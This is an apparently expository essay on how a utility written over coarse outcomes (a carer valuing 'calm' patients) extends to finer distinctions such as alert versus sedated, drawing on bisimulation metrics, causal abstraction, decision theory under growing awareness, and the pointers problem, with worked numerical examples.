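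The carers' behaviour might also suggest that their stated utility leaves something out, if they keep talking to agitated patients when that utility favours the sedative. Or they may think the sedative works less than 70% of the time, in which case talking is the right choice by the coarse utility. We can't tell which explanation is true from their choices alone.

Pulling the utility back through the abstraction map is also only one way to extend it. Whoever gave "calm" a 1 may have been picturing alert patients, and then the sensible extension gives 1 to calm and alert and leaves calm but sedated blank. Or the map itself might be uncertain, so that a sedated patient counts as calm only to some degree. Both ideas are reasonable, but both bring in information about what the author meant, which the numbers 1 and 0 don't contain. (Whether the pulled-back utility hides a real loss is a further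 question.)

The strongest objection is that two states with the same utility can differ in value because they lead to different futures. This is true, which is why the argument requires the coarse transition probabilities to be correct. If alert and sedated patients relapse at different rates, no coarse model with a single "calm" state can meet that requirement.

Grimm and colleagues want a model to be free to drop whatever doesn't affect planning. This is reasonable when the reward is final, so some people will see nothing wrong with the conclusion. But the carer's utility isn't final, because its author wrote it without knowing about the distinction.

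### A second day

A distinction is instrumentally relevant if it helps to predict something people already value, and terminally relevant if people value it for itself. In the single-decision example, alertness can only be terminally relevant, because nothing happens afterwards. Adding a second day to the example makes alertness instrumentally relevant too.

Suppose the carers treat the patient on the first day and do nothing on the second. Alert patients stay calm with probability 0.9 and sedated ones with probability 0.4, while agitated patients never become calm. The utility is still the coarse one, so each calm day counts 1. The coarse model gives every calm patient a 0.85 chance of staying calm.

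| | True calm days | Calm days in the coarse model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.33 | 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1.295 | −0.035 |
| Sedate | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.26 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.665 | +0.405 |

The sedative ranks higher under the coarse model, but talking gives more calm days. The regret is 1.33 − 1.26 = 0.07, and it is a loss of coarse utility alone, so it doesn't depend on assuming that alertness matters.

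The figure of 0.85 is the correct average for a ward where nine in ten calm patients are alert. A ward with equal numbers of alert and sedated patients would give 0.65. But no choice of this number would correct the plan. If the coarse model uses probability c, it values sedating at 0.9(1 + c) and talking at 0.7(1 + c), so sedating comes first whatever c is. To correct the plan, the modeller has to split the calm state into alert and sedated.

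The problem is visible even in the coarse records. Among patients listed as calm after the first day, 90% of those who had a talk are still calm on the second day, against 40% of those who had the sedative. In a Markov model, the next state can't depend on how the patient became calm, so this difference shows that "calm" groups together patients in different states. The modeller could replace it with "calm after talking" and "calm after the sedative", which in this example restores the original distinction. If both groups relapsed at the same rate, the coarse records would look Markov and the modeller would have no reason to split "calm".

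A regret of 0.07 is a poor measure of how much alertness matters to someone who values it for itself. If patients who stay calm also stay in the same condition, and the refined utility applies to both days, talking is still worth 1.33, but sedating is worth 0.4 × 1.26 = 0.504. The regret is then 0.826, about twelve times as large.

Instrumental and terminal relevance can even favor opposite choices. If every sedated patient stayed calm on the second day, sedating would give 1.8 calm days, and under the coarse utility, learning about the distinction would strengthen the case for the sedative. Under the refined utility, sedating would be worth only 0.72, and talking would still be better.

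### Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation metrics are a general tool for finding distinctions like the one in the two-day example. Bisimulation comes from the study of concurrent computer processes. Two states of a decision process are bisimilar if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same total probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Because this definition refers to itself, the groups are found by a simple iterative procedure. It starts with all the states in one group, splits any group whose members differ in rewards or in their chances of reaching other groups, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

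Merging bisimilar states gives a smaller model that preserves every relevant value, but the test for bisimilarity is all or nothing. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) gives an example with four states and one action, in which only the state v can have a reward. Two of the other states are bisimilar if they have the same chance of moving to v, but even a slight difference means they are not bisimilar, although their values are almost equal.

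The remedy is a distance that is small when two states are nearly bisimilar. In one common version,

d(s,t) = maxₐ { |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ W_d( p(·|s,a), p(·|t,a) ) },

where W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, with d as the cost of moving probability from one state to another. When the Wasserstein distance appeared earlier as a measure of model error, the modeller had to choose d. Here the equation determines it. We start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the distances settle at a fixed point. Ferns and colleagues chose this form because it follows the shape of the Bellman equation, and as a result the best achievable values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

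In the patient example, suppose each day contributes the utility of the state the patient is in, with no discounting because the process ends after the second day. On the last day, the distance between two states is the difference in their utilities, which is 0 between alert and sedated and 1 between either of them and agitated. On the first day, alert and sedated still have equal utility, but they lead to different distributions over the next day's states. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a probability of 0.5 from "calm" to "agitated", a distance of 1, so the distance between alert and sedated is 0.5.

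The metric puts patients with white sheets at distance 0 from patients with blue sheets if both groups relapse at the same rates. It therefore treats alertness differently from bedsheet colour, although neither appears in the utility. This is an advantage over total variation, and it is close to what one would want from a measure of instrumental relevance.

Bisimilarity does depend on the reward, however. In the four-state example, setting the reward of v to 0 makes all four states bisimilar, whatever their transitions, because their rewards are then equal. A pulled-back utility likewise makes the states within a cell bisimilar when the coarse transition probabilities are right. They all have the same reward and the same chance of reaching each other cell, as bisimulation requires, so the distances between them are zero. With the refined utility in the two-day example, the distance between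 alert and sedated on the first day rises from 0.5 to 1.34, of which 0.6 is the difference in utility on that day.

*MICo* (2021), a paper on measures of state similarity, traces bisimulation metrics back to work by Desharnais and colleagues on systems without rewards, where states differ in what an observer can see them do, such as which actions are possible. Without a reward, we still have to decide which differences count, by choosing what the observer can check. Alertness counts if the observer can check whether the patient answers a question, and the colour of the sheets counts if the observer can look at them.

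*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the bisimulation distance to states that belong to different models. This removes one limit of value equivalence, which requires both models to have the same states. Unlike regret, the extended distance is symmetric and obeys a triangle inequality across three models.

The distance works well on the two-day example. After the first day, the coarse model's "calm" is at distance 0.05 from alert patients and 0.45 from sedated ones, because these are the differences between its 0.85 chance of staying calm and the true chances. At the start, the fine and coarse versions of "agitated" are therefore 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 apart for talking and 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 apart for sedating, which are the two value errors in the table. The distance between the two versions is the larger error,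 0.405. The best values in the two models, 1.33 and 1.665, differ by 0.335, which is within that bound.

Tao and colleagues also bound the regret of a plan that is optimal in the coarse model. Its regret from any starting state of the fine model is at most 2D/(1 − γ), where D is the largest distance between a fine state and its coarse state. They tested a general version of this bound on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. The bound held every time, whereas an earlier measure of similarity between models was sometimes lower than the true regret.

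In those tests, the researchers generated a reward for every state of both models. When the utility is pulled back from the coarse model and the coarse transitions are correct, D is 0, so the bound implies that the regret is 0. The result can differ only if someone first assigns different rewards to alert and sedated patients.

### The same gap in causal abstraction

Researchers on causal abstraction ran into a similar problem without starting from utilities. They work with structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on random noise. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. An abstraction maps the variables and outcomes of a detailed model to those of a simpler one.

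We can predict the result of an intervention in the simpler model's terms either by intervening in the detailed model and translating the result, or by translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simpler model. The consistency error is the largest distance between the two predictions over all the interventions under test. In the patient example, the error is zero because both methods give a 0.9 chance of calm after the sedative and 0.7 after talking.

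Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) pointed out in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* that a search for the abstraction with the smallest error can map every variable to a single variable with a single value. Both routes then lead to the only possible outcome, so the error is zero.

They proposed adding a penalty for lost information. To calculate it, they rebuild the detailed distribution from the simple one, dividing probability evenly among the outcomes that the abstraction merges, and measure how far the result is from the original. In their example, the abstraction removes the stress variable from a model of stress, smoking and cancer. The consistency error is zero, but the information loss is about 0.44.

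Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) give a sharper example in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*. A laboratory compares two simplifications of its lung cancer model. One keeps smoking and a health index and has a consistency error of 0.385. The other has a single state and an error of zero, although it "trivially carries no information". A utility defined on that single state, when pulled back to the detailed model, would give every outcome the same number. Every plan would then be optimal, so regret would also be zero.

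The 2023 paper defines several alternative measures, including information loss. This measure translates an intervention into the simpler model, translates the outcome back, and compares it with the detailed model's own prediction. Information loss is never smaller than the consistency error. To test whether the choice of measure matters, the paper compares car accident predictions from two abstractions, one learned by minimising consistency error and the other by minimising information loss.

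| Predicted probability of a car accident | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.679 | 0.766 |
| Abstraction with least consistency error | 0.256 | 0.341 |
| Abstraction with least information loss | 0.427 | 0.680 |

The abstraction with the least information loss did better, though it was still far off for non-smokers. On another task, in which the two models had to agree on patients' health index, the abstraction chosen for consistency did better. With it, the two models gave non-smokers probabilities of 0.607 and 0.600, compared with 0.413 and 0.498 with the abstraction chosen to minimize information loss. So even here, the right measure depends on what people want to do with the model.

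Information loss would detect the merger of alert and sedated patients, but like total variation, it can give the same weight to a merger of bedsheet colours. The 2022 paper suggests that a customised measure could give more weight to the more important parts of a system, though someone would have to specify which parts those are.

Testing a model in more settings doesn't fill the gap either. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) requires an abstraction to hold across a range of background conditions. A similar test could show that the coarse model in the two-day example is wrong, because its 0.85 fails in any ward with a different mix of alert and sedated patients. But the paper's error measure still compares distributions over the simpler model's outcomes, so it is zero under all conditions if the coarse transition probabilities are right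 under all of them.

The clearest link between causal abstraction and value comes from Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The paper relates a bandit with a detailed causal model to one with a simpler model, and asks how far the expected reward of an action can change between them. The answer is a bound with two terms:

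|μ(a) − μ′(a′)| ≤ e + s,

where a′ is the translation of action a, and μ and μ′ are the expected rewards in the detailed and the simpler model. The term e is a consistency error for rewards. The term s, the reward discrepancy, is the largest distance between the rewards an action produces in the detailed model and the same rewards after translation into the simpler model's terms.

The patient fits this scheme if the refined utility is the detailed reward. The consistency error e is 0. The translation changes the reward for calm but sedated from 0.4 to 1, and the sedative produces that outcome with probability 0.9. The paper uses a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared differences and takes the square root, which gives s = √(0.9 × 0.6²), or about 0.57. The actual gap in the expected reward of sedating is 0.54, just inside the bound.

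Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues also prove that an abstraction with no consistency error can still translate the best action in the detailed model into one that isn't best in the simpler model. This happens with the patient, for whom talking is best by the refined utility and sedating is best by the coarse one. It cannot happen if e + s is at most half the gap between the best action and the next best. Here half the gap is 0.17 and the discrepancy is 0.57, so the condition does not rule it out.

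All of this needs a reward on the detailed model. If the only candidate is the pulled-back utility, the rewards before and after translation are identical, so the reward discrepancy s is 0 and the bound guarantees that nothing has changed. For s to be nonzero, the carer would have to supply the 0.4.

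## What a utility on coarse outcomes says about finer ones

When asked, the carer may find it easy to give "calm but sedated" a value of 0.4. It is harder to tell whether they already held that value when they wrote down a 1 for "calm". If they did, regret under the pulled-back utility is zero despite a real loss. Otherwise, zero may have been the right answer at the time. The carer's 1 can be understood in at least four ways, which lead to different answers.

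| What the 1 for "calm" is | Value of calm but sedated | Is zero regret correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The carer's complete view of calm patients | 1 | Yes |
| An average over kinds of calm | Already settled, but the average doesn't reveal it | Only if sedating is still the better choice |
| The only value there was before anyone drew the distinction | None until the carer considers it | Yes before that, perhaps not after |
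| The value of a real condition that the carer calls "calm" | Depends on whether sedated patients have that condition | Only if they have it, or sedating is better anyway |

### Taking the coarse utility as complete

Nobody can describe an outcome in full detail, so every evaluation has to stop at some level of detail. On the simplest view, value belongs to outcomes as the person describes them, and nothing below that level counts. The philosopher Edward McClennen took this position in 1990, in a passage that Thoma and Weisberg quote in *Risk writ large* (2017). He compared the outcomes at which a person stops to "black boxes" whose contents make no difference to the evaluation. On this view, calm but sedated is worth 1, and the carer loses nothing by sedating.

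An advantage of this view is that it doesn't credit people with opinions they have never formed. But Thoma and Weisberg point out that the same person will care about the missing detail in other choices. Someone deciding whether to accept a million dollars may not think about interest rates, or about an illness that could stop them enjoying the money, but both will matter to them in other decisions. A carer who gives every calm patient a 1 at work might be upset to find their own mother too drowsy to talk. If people ultimately value outcomes only as described in the decision at hand, then what they ultimately value changes from one decision to the next. Thoma and Weisberg suspect that most decision theorists would not accept this.

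### Small worlds and grand worlds

Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the standard theory of expected utility, noted that even an apparently certain outcome is a gamble. A person who receives a million dollars may still lose it in a lawsuit or a stock market crash. A small world describes a decision only as far as outcomes like "a million dollars" or "calm". In a grand world, the outcomes are detailed enough to specify everything the person cares about.

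*Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how Savage illustrated the difference with two proverbs. In a small world, people can always look before they leap, because they can think through every possibility in advance. In a large world, they have to cross some bridges when they come to them, as the carer does on first meeting a sedated patient.

If the finer outcomes already have values, a coarse utility can be an average of them. Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on this idea in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It gives a desirability to every proposition a person can consider, including propositions about what they will do. For any proposition X and any list of possibilities E₁, E₂, … of which exactly one is true,

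des(X) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ|X) des(X and Eᵢ).

If half of all calm patients are alert, worth 1, and half are sedated, worth 0.4, then "calm" has a desirability of 0.7.

An average lies between the values it averages. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers one museum to another, and who should therefore rank "one or the other" between the two. So if "calm" is worth 1 and includes both sedated and alert calm, either both are worth 1, or one is worth more and the other less. The average doesn't show how much more or less. If 5% of calm patients are sedated, a value of 1 for "calm" could come from 0.4 for sedated patients and 1.03 for alert ones, or from 0 and 1.05.

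Jeffrey's formula gives the same result however finely we divide the possibilities. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance. Suppose half a dose of the sedative leaves 40% of patients calm and alert (utility 1), 40% calm but sedated (0.4), and 20% agitated (0). With these three outcomes, the value of half a dose is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. If we combine the two calm outcomes, calm after half a dose is worth 0.7, the average of 1 and 0.4, and 0.8 × 0.7 is also 0.56.

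Joyce argues that any reasonable theory of choice needs this property, because people only face small-world decisions. Savage's rule multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome it produces. We can rely on it only when the outcomes specify everything the person cares about.

### Why one average for "calm" can fail

Even with partition invariance, a single number for each coarse outcome isn't enough. Suppose the carer does hold the refined values, and that 95% of the calm patients they have seen were alert. The average value of calm is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97. If the carer uses this figure for both treatments, sedating scores higher.

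| Value used for calm | Sedating | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, the average over past patients | 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873 | 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.679 |
| A separate average for each treatment | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

The 95% figure reflects past practice. If the carers had talked to about 96% of agitated patients and sedated the rest, 95% of calm patients would be alert. But every patient who becomes calm after the sedative is drowsy, so the figure is wrong for sedated patients.

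Collecting more data doesn't correct the plan. If the carers start sedating everyone, the average value of calm falls to 0.4, so sedating scores 0.36 and talking scores 0.28. Sedating scores higher whenever calm has a single value above that of agitated, because it calms more patients. A single value for calm gives the right score for both treatments only if calm patients are equally well off, on average, after either.

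Joyce avoids the problem by valuing each outcome separately for each act. The value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(E would result from A) U(A and E),

where U(A and E) is the average utility of the finer outcomes in E if the person does A. So "calm after talking" and "calm after the sedative" get different values. The formula uses the probability that an act would bring about an outcome, because an act can be a sign of a good result without causing it. This makes no difference to the patient example, where the treatments cause the outcomes.

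Other causal theories require a sufficiently detailed description. According to *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, David Lewis called a set of states "rich" if, once we know the act and the state, no further fact about how outcomes depend on acts would change the value. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) responds to Joyce with a variant of Lewis's theory meant for small-world decisions.

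If the carer's 1 is an average of this kind, the regret of zero is wrong, because the finer outcomes already had their own values and sedating loses 0.34. The separate averages correct the plan, but calculating them requires the 0.4 that the coarse utility leaves out.

### Averages and attitudes to risk

Partition invariance also depends on ordinary probability-weighted averaging of utilities. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility is designed for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible gain in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

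Thoma and Weisberg apply this to a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. Its value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we first merge the two worse outcomes, their combined value is (1/2)² = 1/4, and the gamble's value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Merging the outcomes lowers the gamble's value, even though we used the theory's own rule to value the merged outcome. Buchak accepts that the theory applies only to final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on anything further.

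That restriction can undermine the best-known success of Buchak's theory. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, known as the Allais paradox, while Buchak's theory allows it. But a million dollars doesn't guarantee how the rest of a life will go. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where a million dollars adds 1. The first gamble then scored 0.900 and the sure million 0.887, so the theory no longer explained the usual choice. They could recover that choice only with much narrower curves or very specific attitudes to risk.

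A carer who weighs risks in this way can't rely on one value for "calm" if the kinds of calm differ in value. (Under the pulled-back utility, they don't.)

### Values that appear with the distinction

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, raises a doubt about the averaging view, which requires people to evaluate coarse outcomes as if they were aware of the finer ones. If they can do that, it is unclear why they can't think of the finer outcomes themselves. Dietrich uses averaging as a "classical" benchmark and develops a theory that does not require it.

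The carer may instead have had no value for "calm but sedated" until they considered it. This is most plausible when someone couldn't have imagined the outcome. Dietrich contrasts a cook who forgets to ask how salty a dish will be with a person who has never experienced a certain flavour. The cook presumably already has a view on salt, but it is hard to see what would determine the other person's view of the flavour. A carer who has seen many drowsy people is more like the cook.

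Dietrich also says it may be a failure of rationality for a person's outcomes to leave out features that they "would care about" if they considered them. This makes it harder to claim that the carer had no relevant values beforehand, since they would already have answered 0.4 if asked. A defender of that claim can reply that the answer might depend on how someone asks. A carer who first sees a sedated patient resting peacefully might give a higher value than one who first sees a patient struggling to speak.

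Economists and philosophers have studied how people should revise their attitudes when they become aware of new possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) deals mainly with probabilities. When people discover a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose a carer expects the sedative to leave 90% of patients calm and 10% agitated, then learns that it makes 20% sick instead. The old probabilities become 0.72 and 0.08, still in a ratio of nine to one.

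Karni and Vierø also assume that people continue to rank gambles over familiar outcomes as before. As Dietrich notes, their model can add outcomes but can't split them. "Calm but sedated" would therefore have to be added as a newly discovered outcome, as syphilis was for Europeans after the voyages to the New World (one of Karni and Vierø's examples). If the carer now uses "calm" only for alert patients, "calm" keeps its value of 1 and "agitated" keeps its value of 0, but the value of "calm but sedated" is still undetermined.

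Dietrich's theory does cover splitting. When people's awareness changes, surviving outcomes keep their utilities, except that the scale's zero point and unit may change. The probabilities of surviving events keep their ratios. In the patient example, only "agitated" survives the split, and moving the zero point can change its utility to any number. The rule for utilities therefore allows any values for the two kinds of calm.

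It even allows a utility of 1 for "calm", 0.8 for "calm and alert" and 0.4 for "calm but sedated", with 0 for "agitated" throughout. The averaging view rules this out because "calm" is worth more than either of the finer outcomes it includes. Dietrich's natural explanation for such cases is that the person thought of the coarse outcome as a single thing and never considered what it included.

### Does the old value of "calm" survive?

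Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, question whether old attitudes should carry over at all, and give a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. Someone going to the cinema knows the film will be in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. They then realize that the difficulty of the language matters too. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and they associate easy language with thrillers. So they now find a thriller more likely relative to a comedy than they did before, although they have only divided the old possibilities more finely.

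Similarly, a carer on the ward who realizes that drugs can make people drowsy may suspect that the sedative only hides agitation, and so lower their estimate of how often it calms patients. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that growing awareness replaces the whole set of possibilities and can change how a person understands a familiar proposition. If the carer's understanding of "calm" changes, we may not be able to infer anything about the new outcomes from its old utility of 1.

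de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the opposite view, that growing awareness always consists in dividing old possibilities more finely. In her example, someone who has heard of novels and poetry collections, but not of short stories, wonders what kind of book is inside some wrapping paper. Since the two genres they know don't cover everything, they must also have some degree of belief in "something else". When they learn about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Every old proposition survives as a combination of new ones.

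On this view, "calm" survives as "calm and alert, or calm but sedated". de Canson is concerned with degrees of belief, but if the carer's utility for "calm" also survives, Jeffrey's formula turns it into an equation. With w as the share of calm patients who are alert,

w × (value of alert) + (1 − w) × (value of sedated) = 1.

This gives only one equation for two unknowns. When few calm patients are sedated, their value hardly affects the total, so the old utility of 1 barely limits what that value can be.

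### Expecting to learn more

Sometimes people suspect that their description of an outcome leaves something out but can't say what. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) suggests that they value such an outcome by asking how someone exactly like them, but more aware, would judge it. The paper responds to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that the principles of rational choice can't tell people whether to become parents, because only having a child can teach them what it is like.

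If v is a person's present value function and v₁⁺, v₂⁺, … are the ones they might have once they are more aware, the present value of an outcome o should be

v(o) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) vᵢ⁺(o).

The formula assumes that the person is sure their awareness will grow and that nothing else about them will change. They must also expect their probabilities for events they can already describe to stay the same, and must not mind which values they end up with.

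Suppose the carer thinks a more aware version of themselves would be equally likely to give calm after the sedative a 1 or a 0.4. Its present value is then 0.7. If calm after talking is still worth 1, sedating has a value of 0.63 and talking 0.7, so the carer should talk. They should sedate only if they are more than 63% sure of the higher value. (A theorem described in a later section concerns what it is worth to refine one's values before choosing.)

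One objection is that nobody could have sensible probabilities for values they don't yet hold. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people can observe others who are like them but better informed, and can learn from similar past decisions. Grant and Quiggin had suggested that people should expect the unexpected to be bad, but Steele and Stefánsson think experience supports more specific lessons. For example, surprises after a career change may be moderately good or moderately bad. A carer could similarly consider how often new drugs have had unwelcome effects.

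However, the method only helps people who already suspect that a coarse outcome might leave something out. If the carer has never considered this about "calm", the formula has nothing to average, and calm after the sedative keeps its value of 1.

### When a small world is good enough

The value of calm but sedated doesn't always matter to the decision. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which the best plan in a small world is also part of the best plan in the full one. The full utility must have the form

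u = u₁ + u₂ + k u₁u₂,

where u₁ depends only on the choices and events the person has considered, and u₂ only on those they have overlooked. The constant k must keep both 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ positive, so that neither part can reverse the ranking of the other. The events the person has considered must also be statistically independent of the ones they have overlooked, although this isn't necessary if k is 0.

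Suppose the heating on the ward makes half the patients drowsy whatever their treatment, and drowsiness always lowers utility by 0.3. The expected utility of each treatment then falls by 0.15. Sedating still has the higher expected utility, 0.75 against 0.55, so a carer who has never thought about drowsiness makes the right choice. But if the sedative itself causes the drowsiness, a choice the carer has considered affects a consequence they have overlooked. The utility then no longer separates in the required way, and the small world can lead to the wrong plan.

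Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". They also draw a lesson for anyone advising a less aware person. Pointing out further possibilities may lead that person to a better decision if the conditions fail, but only gives them more to think about if the conditions hold. The conditions are more useful to such an adviser than to the carer, who can't check whether drowsiness is separable without first thinking of it.

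### Values that refer to things in the world

So far, the value of calm but sedated has depended on the carer's explicit, implicit or future attitudes. It might also depend on what the word "calm" refers to. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the observation that people care about how things really are. They want others to be happy, not just to look happy. But happiness, like most of what people value, is a variable in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. The "pointers problem" is to work out what such variables correspond to, if anything, in the real world or in someone else's model. Wentworth's main concern is an AI system that tries to help a person while using a different model from theirs.

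One of the essay's examples is a smiling face that turns out to be a rictus, a fixed grin with no happiness behind it. A sedated patient may be a similar case. If the carer used "calm" to mean peace of mind, and sedated patients don't have it, then the utility of 1 never applied to them, and the carer didn't get what they wanted, even if they never find out. If "calm" meant only that the patient isn't shouting or struggling, sedated patients qualify and zero regret is correct.

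This view explains why a carer who learns what the sedative does may naturally say that those patients were never really calm, rather than that the carer's own values have changed. It also explains how people can be mistaken about whether they got what they wanted.

It is hard to say what determines the reference. Wentworth asks what it would mean to satisfy someone who values the happiness of ghosts, when there are no ghosts. Other concepts, such as "tree", do seem to match something. Even an alien might recognize the pattern, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

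Predictive power doesn't determine what the carer means by "calm". In the basic example, alert and sedated patients relapse at the same rate, so the category of all calm patients predicts agitation as well as the two narrower ones. The narrower categories also predict whether a patient can hold a conversation, but whether the carer meant to include that is what we are trying to find out. The carer's behaviour doesn't resolve this either. As Wentworth notes, people act on their estimates, so a carer who can't tell alert patients from sedated ones will treat them alike, whatever the carer values.

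A review published below Wentworth's essay compares the problem to de Blanc's and proposes a formal solution. The solution starts with a fixed model that contains the concepts the person's values refer to. Every hypothesis about the world must refine this model, and its rewards are the original rewards pulled back along the refinement. This lets people value things they never observe without knowing the correct model in advance.

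The outcome "calm but sedated" therefore has a utility of 1. If the carer meant peace of mind, someone would have to add a state for that to the fixed model. The proposal also doesn't cover a later model that doesn't refine the original one.

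## Comparing models when neither refines the other

Pulling a utility back through an abstraction map works only if every state of one model belongs to a single state of the other. If neither model refines the other, the two are cross-cutting and don't meet this condition.

Suppose agitated patients, like calm ones, can be either alert or sedated. The carer's model tracks only mood, and a monitoring machine's model tracks only alertness. Some alert patients are calm and others are agitated, so no function can map "alert" to a single correct mood. We can only map it to a probability distribution, which gives the share of alert patients in each mood. The same is true of "sedated".

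The carer's utility is still 1 for calm and 0 for agitated. We can translate it into the machine's terms by giving each machine state the average utility of the patients in it, as Jeffrey's formula would. Under current practice, 50% of patients are calm and alert and 30% are agitated and alert, so "alert" has an average utility of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The ward then starts sedating patients routinely.

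| | Current practice | Routine sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and alert | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Calm but sedated | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Agitated and alert | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agitated but sedated | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Translated utility of "alert" | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Translated utility of "sedated" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The ranking of the machine's two states flips, although the carer values exactly what they valued before.

The ranking by regret also reverses. Suppose the machine must choose between a treatment that always leaves patients alert and one that always leaves them sedated. Sedating has a regret of 0.125 under the utility translated from current practice, but no regret under the one translated from routine sedation, where keeping patients alert has a regret of 0.4. The translated utility and any regret we compute from it therefore depend on the policy that produced the frequencies.

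Each translation gives the right average for its own policy, 0.6 for current practice and 0.82 for routine sedation. It can be badly wrong about the other policy. With the utility translated from current practice, routine sedation appears to be worth 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.525, so the machine would reject a change that raises the carer's stated utility by 0.22. (If the refined utility gives both kinds of agitated patient a 0, current practice is in fact better, by 0.54 to 0.388. The machine would then be right by luck, since its utility contains no information about how the carer feels about sedation.)

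### The common refinement and the common coarsening

The common refinement of two cross-cutting models has a state for every pair of states, one from each model, that can occur together, which gives four states here. The common coarsening is the most detailed model that coarsens both. To find it, we merge two states of one model whenever some state of the other overlaps both, and repeat until nothing is left to merge. "Calm" and "agitated" both overlap "alert", so they merge, and the common coarsening has only one state, "patient".

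We can pull the carer's utility back to the common refinement in the usual way, giving 1 to both calm states and 0 to both agitated ones. This doesn't require frequencies, so the utility no longer depends on past policy. Regret on the four states correctly shows that a machine loses 0.22 of the carer's stated utility by sticking with current practice. But, as with the original pair of models, this regret reflects a loss of alertness only through its effect on mood.

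The two models also don't determine the probabilities on the common refinement. Under current practice, 60% of patients are calm according to the carer's records, and 80% are alert according to the machine's. The share who are both calm and alert could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

| Share calm and alert | Translated utility of "alert" | Translated utility of "sedated" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
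| 0.48 (mood and alertness independent) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (the true share) | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

Separate records of mood and alertness, even perfect ones, aren't enough to determine which machine state is better for the carer. Someone has to observe mood and alertness in the same patients. Separate records also don't determine the joint transition probabilities, because many joint models can be consistent with both original models.

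The common coarsening needs no joint records, but if it has only one state, regret is always zero. It is more useful when the models share a distinction. For example, if both record when a patient goes home, the common coarsening has the states "on the ward" and "at home", and a comparison can show whether the models disagree about discharges. It still can't express a preference for calm patients over agitated ones on the ward.

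Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, chooses between two ways of summarising an agent's history by comparing each with their common refinement, which is the pair of summaries taken together. If only one summary leads to the same best values and actions as the pair, Hutter prefers that one. If both do, the agent can use the smaller one, and if neither does, it should keep the pair.

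The result depends on the reward. If alertness doesn't affect later mood, mood is the better summary under the carer's utility. A reward for alertness could equally favour the machine's model. The comparison can therefore show which model serves a given utility better, but not whose utility to use.

### When the frequencies depend on the policy

Hutter's paper also gives a general way to translate coarse states into fine ones. For each coarse state and action, it defines a probability distribution over the detailed histories that the state summarises, which serves as a "stochastic inverse" of the abstraction map. If all the histories that a coarse state summarises have the same best achievable value for each action, any such distribution leads to the right plan. Otherwise, the choice of distribution can affect the plan, and an agent that estimates the distribution from experience gets one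 that depends on its own behaviour.

An example in the paper shows how this can reverse a plan. An agent is in state 0 or state 1 and chooses between actions α and β. Action α always leads to state 0, while β leads to either state with equal probability.

| | Reward for α | Reward for β |
|---|---|---|
| In state 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| In state 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent that considers only the next reward should always choose α, which gives a higher reward in both states. Suppose we merge the states and assign each action its average reward over the states an agent visits if it always takes that action. An agent that always takes α stays in state 0, where its reward averages 1/6. One that always takes β spends half its time in each state and averages 1/4, so β has the higher reward in the merged model. Hutter notes that similar examples exist for every discount factor below 1.

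Earlier, a separate average for each treatment corrected the carer's plan because each average covered the outcomes that the treatment causes. In Hutter's example, the averages cover the states in which the agent acts, and using the same weights for both actions would restore the right answer.

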